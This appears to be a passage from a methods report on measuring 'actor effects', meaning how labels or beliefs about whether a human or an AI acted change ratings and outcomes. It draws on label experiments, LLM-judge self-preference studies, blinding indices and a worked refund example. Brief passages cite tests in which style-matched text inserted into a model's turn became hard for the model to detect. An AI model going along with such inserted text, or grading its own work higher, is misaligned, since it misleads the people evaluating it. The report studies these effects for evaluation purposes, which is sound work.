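
Waiting for more capable judges is unlikely to reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce it and could increase it.

Changing the style of the answers is more promising for reducing self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measured the bias as the gap between a judge's scores for its own answers and those of three outside models. Both the style of the answers and the data used in the later stages of the judge's training affected this gap, and changing either could reduce it. The story selections are the extreme case because they had no individual wording.

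If one model rewrites every candidate, including the human's, a grader that scores that model's style higher gives them all the same bonus, so the bonus no longer decides which one wins. But rewriting can introduce mistakes, and it replaces the original wording, which is a problem when the grader should assess wording, as in an essay or a reply to a worried patient.

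## How to test for an actor effect, and when to correct for it

Rewriting every answer in one style stops a grader from rewarding its own style, but it doesn't show how much that preference affected the grades. To measure an actor effect, an experimenter has to keep the situation and the action fixed while separately varying who really acted and who the recipient is told acted.

Many experiments vary only the label on a work or only its real origin. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) point out in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that label studies usually use only human-made material, so they cannot show whether real origin matters. They varied both by showing thirty people real and AI-generated faces with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label, while recording brain activity and eye movements. Brain responses varied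 with the label but did not clearly differ between real and generated faces.

### Four versions of the refund offer

Suppose that the online shop's customers react to the name under a refund offer, and that the AI also writes slightly worse messages than the staff. The shop randomly assigns complaints to four groups, all of which receive a refund offer. The success rates are:

| | Signed by a human | Signed by the AI |
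|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 80% | 65% |
| Written by the AI | 75% | 60% |

Changing the signature from human to AI causes a drop of 15 percentage points, whoever wrote the message, and changing the writer from human to AI causes a drop of 5 points, whoever signed it. Together these drops make up the 20-point actor effect between a human's ordinary offer and the AI's. The 5 points cover everything except the label, such as wording and speed of reply.

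The shop can get the same split without the group in which a human signs the AI's message, which EU disclosure law might forbid. The drop from 80% to 65% is the effect of the signature, and the drop from 65% to 60% is the rest. But without that group, the shop cannot check whether the two effects add up. If the AI's messages succeeded 70% of the time under a human name, the AI signature would lower the success rate by 15 points for human-written messages but only 10 for the AI's.

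Such interactions can be large. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, placing an action in a model's own turn generally shifted the model's ratings most when it had actually taken that action.

The two parts can also cancel each other out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment that varied both the true and the stated source of replies to people seeking to feel heard. People generally rated the AI's replies as more supportive, but they felt less heard when they believed an AI had replied. With accurate labels, AI and human replies scored the same, so comparing only those replies would have suggested that the source made no difference.

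Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, swapped the labels on pairs of short passages, one by the writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4. They randomly assigned 556 people to groups and asked them to choose the passage that better matched a given literary style. Thirteen language models did the same task.

| Labels on the passages | People chose GPT-4's | Language models chose GPT-4's |
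|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's passage 13.7 points more often when the label credited it to Queneau, and the models chose it 34.3 points more often. For people, the average of the two labelled conditions is 54.7%, close to the result without labels, so true and false labels seem to have shifted choices by about the same amount. Queneau's name may have added prestige. The models were similarly biased when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but Haverals and Martin did not test this with people.

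### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. To tell 80% from 60%, that is about 80 cases per group. To tell 65% from 60%, it is about 1,470. A test large enough to find the whole actor effect can therefore easily miss the part that comes from the AI's writing.

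With all four groups, the shop can compare human and AI writing under both signatures and average the results. This reduces the total from 2,940 cases with two groups to about 2,560, or 640 per group. Detecting an interaction takes far more cases. If the AI's messages succeeded 70% of the time under a human name, the interaction would be 5 points, and the shop would need about 2,600 cases per group to detect it.

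Small experiments often find no significant effect because they can't reliably detect small ones. In *Know Your Author* (2026), about 250 people rated short stories. The average rating was 4.72 for stories labelled as human-written, 4.52 for those labelled as AI-written and 4.37 for unlabelled ones. These differences were not significant, but with about 85 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 points or more. The result is therefore weak evidence that labels don't matter.

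The same applies to the opening round of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' cooperation game, where the label made no significant difference. They told 330 people that their partner was human and 368 that it was a bot. With one decision per person, detecting a difference between 50% and 40% cooperation takes about 385 people per group. Their first-round estimate is compatible with an effect of up to about 10 percentage points, as large as the effect they found over the whole game.

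Asking each person for several judgements reduces the number of people needed. *Label Over Logic* (2026) calculated that 470 people would give a 95% chance of detecting a small interaction between a comment's source label and whether it contained a fallacy. Each person saw comments with and without fallacies, but only one kind of source label. Showing each person several labels would reduce the number needed further, but people might guess what the experiment is about. Haverals and Martin kept each person in one labelling condition to avoid this.

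### Whether people believed the label

A label can affect people only if they notice it, and usually only if they believe it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports how many people believed the labels in an experiment where all the political messages came from an AI. Of the people shown an AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown a human label. The messages moved views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label reduced this shift by about 1 point compared with the human label, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points. Since nearly everyone believed the labels, disbelief cannot explain the small difference.

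When some people don't believe a label, the measured effect is smaller than the effect of the belief itself. In that experiment, the labels changed the share of people who believed that an AI was the author by at least 84 percentage points. If the shop's signature changed beliefs by 84 points and worked only through them, a measured drop of 15 points would mean that the belief itself causes a drop of about 18 points (15/0.84).

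An unlabelled condition is not neutral, because people may still assume that a human or an AI acted. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. A label can also attract attention whatever it says. In Mitrevska and colleagues' experiment, faces with either label produced a stronger early brain response than unlabelled faces, and people looked at them in more, shorter glances. Comparing a human label with an AI label avoids this problem because both conditions have a label.

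People may also notice that a label is false. A response associated with re-evaluation was stronger when a label contradicted a face's real origin than when there was no label. The researchers had selected generated faces that people tended to recognise as artificial, so viewers may have noticed the contradiction. Similarly, a customer who sees a human name under a message that sounds AI-written might suspect deception, which would make the 75% in the shop's table too low.

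Staff can also carry out an assigned action differently from one they chose. In an example from *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, mothers assigned to start breastfeeding may continue for a different length of time from mothers who choose to start, so the effect on the baby's weight may differ too. An employee who has to offer a refund against their own judgement may write a less convincing message. The shop can reduce this problem by setting the wording in advance.

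### How clinical trials check that blinding held

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment or, in this case, who acted. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most trials never measure whether their blinding worked.

In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly chose whether an AI or a sonographer (a specialist who performs scans) would first estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat in 3,495 heart scans. A cardiologist then revised each estimate without knowing whether the AI or the sonographer had made it. Cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

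Afterwards, the cardiologists guessed who had made each estimate. They were right for 32% of the scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about the rest. A common measure, the Bang index, is calculated separately for each group:

index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses.

The blinding index is 0 if people guess no better than chance and 1 if everyone guesses correctly. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) calculates 0.07 for the AI's estimates and 0.09 for the sonographers', both well within the usual limit of 0.2.

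The index can miss a failure when many people are unsure. If 15 of 100 people in each group guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know, the index is 0.15, a passing score, even though everyone who guessed was right.

The blinding index can also suggest a failure when both groups believe the same thing. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues describe an acupuncture trial in which all 42 patients who had real acupuncture and 19 of the 21 who had a sham treatment thought theirs was real. The index was 1 for the real group and −0.81 for the sham group. An unlabelled chatbot trial could produce the same pattern if nearly all customers assumed a human was writing. The comparison between AI and staff would then be fair, but both success rates would apply only to messages that customers believe a human wrote.

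### What existing records can show

A company that cannot run an experiment can still learn about actor effects from its records. Besides the query record, it needs a log of who carried out each action, what the recipient was told about the actor, and everything that influenced who handled the case.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, provide a way to analyse such records. In their main example, the treatment is surgery and the version is the surgeon. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome if a patient receives treatment a in version k. For the shop, a is the refund and k is the actor. The average outcome is

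average Y(a, k) = Σ P(c) × average outcome when actor k took action a in cases of type c,

where the sum runs over all types of case c, and P(c) is the share of each type among all cases.

In the earlier case, humans and the AI had equal overall success rates only because staff handled mostly hard complaints. If half of all complaints are easy, reweighting gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% for humans and 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50% for the AI. This reveals the 20-point actor effect and shows that the AI's refunds would succeed only half the time if it handled every complaint.

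This works only if humans and the AI have handled comparable cases within each type. If staff take over from angry customers and the log does not record anger, the "hard" cases staff handle are not comparable to the AI's. Both actors must also have handled enough cases of every type. With only 20 hard cases from the AI, its 30% success rate would have a margin of error of about 20 points, and with none, reweighting is impossible. The shop can ignore anything that affects only who answers, such as the staff rota.

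Sometimes the average over all versions is the right number to use. VanderWeele and Hernan give the example of a patient who must decide whether to have surgery but cannot choose the surgeon. If staff always send 30% of the shop's offers, refunds succeed more often than replacements, 66% of the time compared with 63%. The shop could still do better by having staff offer refunds and the AI offer replacements, which would satisfy 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 63% = 68% of customers.

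*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) compares human and machine accuracy in systems that pass some cases to an expert. If engineers can run the classifier on the deferred cases, they can compare its answers with the expert's. This comparison is enough for a diagnosis whose correctness doesn't depend on who makes it. It would not reveal an actor effect in the shop, because customers can't respond to offers the AI didn't send.

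When the classifier's answers are missing, Palomba and colleagues compare cases on either side of the deferral threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose the shop passes every complaint with a difficulty score of 70 or more to staff. Complaints that score 69 and 70 are almost equally hard, but different actors handle them, so a jump in the success rate between those scores suggests that the change of actor caused it. Staff and the AI may choose refunds for different customers, so the shop would have to make the same offer on both sides of the threshold to isolate the actor effect.

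The result applies only near the threshold, and it relies on few cases. Many of Palomba and colleagues' estimates on four real datasets were not significant. But in one hate-speech system that deferred about a tenth of its cases, humans were 35 points more accurate than the machine at the threshold.

### When to remove the effect and when to keep it

If the AI will later sign its own messages, customers' reactions to its name are part of the result, so the shop needs the 60% success rate from its table. A blinded trial in which customers believe that a human is writing would give 75%, and the shop would wrongly choose refunds over replacements. Even perfect blinding would not prevent this mistake, because the trial would still leave out customers' reactions to the AI's name.

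If the shop instead wants to know how well the AI writes, for example to choose between two models, it has to remove the effect of the name. The AI's messages do 5 points worse than the staff's under either signature. Comparing 80% with 60% would include the effect of the name and make the gap in writing look four times as large, at 20 points.

The trial by He and colleagues gives good evidence that the AI's first estimates needed less correction. But a hospital whose software labels estimates as the AI's cannot assume that its cardiologists will change only 16.8% of them. To find out how many they would change, it would need a second trial with the labels visible.

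Measuring the two parts separately also reduces the work of later updates. If customers get used to AI but the AI's writing stays the same, the shop only has to remeasure the effect of the signature. For a 15-point effect, that takes about 135 staff-written messages per signature.

### What each method costs

Blinding removes reactions to the label, but it can restrict what the AI does. In the trial by He and colleagues, the AI could have measured every heartbeat in a scan. The researchers showed cardiologists its measurement of only one, because showing more would have revealed that it came from an AI, so the trial may have understated what the AI can do. Blinding real customers may also be illegal.

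**Style matching** removes clues in the wording, but that may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it made inserted text hard for Claude Opus 4.5 to detect, but wording had little effect on whether the model went along with the text. Style matching also changes the action, which is a problem if the evaluator also wants to judge the wording.

**Random assignment of the actor** removes selection effects but keeps the actor effect in the estimate, so it suits an AI that will act openly. The drawback is that the AI receives some cases it handles badly, while staff spend time on easy ones. To limit this, the shop could randomise only 5% of 10,000 complaints and route the rest as usual. With 250 complaints per actor, it could reliably detect a gap of about 12 percentage points, but not one of 5. If mistakes can't be undone, randomising even 5% of cases may be too risky.

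**Modelling the actor** means estimating a separate result for each actor. This uses all the data and shows who should do what, whereas deleting human-controlled steps discards data and can introduce selection bias. But each estimate uses fewer cases. With 50 refund offers from the AI, a success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The method also requires an accurate log and, like reweighting, comparable cases.

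Which of these methods you can use depends on who or what can tell the actors apart. The table below compares the eight cases, including those where the bias comes mainly from selection.

| Case | Who or what can tell | Channel | Which way the bias runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners that ask a human | Clients | Signature, or the date once the human rarely writes | Guarantees make the machine look as safe as the human when it may not be |
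| Agents that a supervisor can interrupt | The physical or software environment | Human help that the log leaves out, such as carrying a robot indoors | Stops and mistakes look less costly than they are when the agent is alone |
| Records that mix human and machine actions | Usually nobody | The human's hidden knowledge and different situations | Either way: too optimistic after a good expert, too pessimistic after a bad one |
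| Experts who receive deferred cases | The expert | A message, or an unusual mix of cases | Either way: the expert may do better or worse than during labelling |
| Customers, partners and code reviewers | The people who receive the work | Names, labels, voice and style | Usually against the AI, so tests under a human name overrate it |
| Websites | The site's software | Software name, network address, signature and behaviour | Private copies overrate agents, and tests with an unverified agent name can underrate them |
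| Models that continue inserted text | The model | Wording, formatting and contradictions | Often makes the model look safer, but can do the opposite |
| Model graders | The grader | Position in the conversation, wording and labels | Usually towards the grader's own work, but against AI when labels contrast it with a human's |
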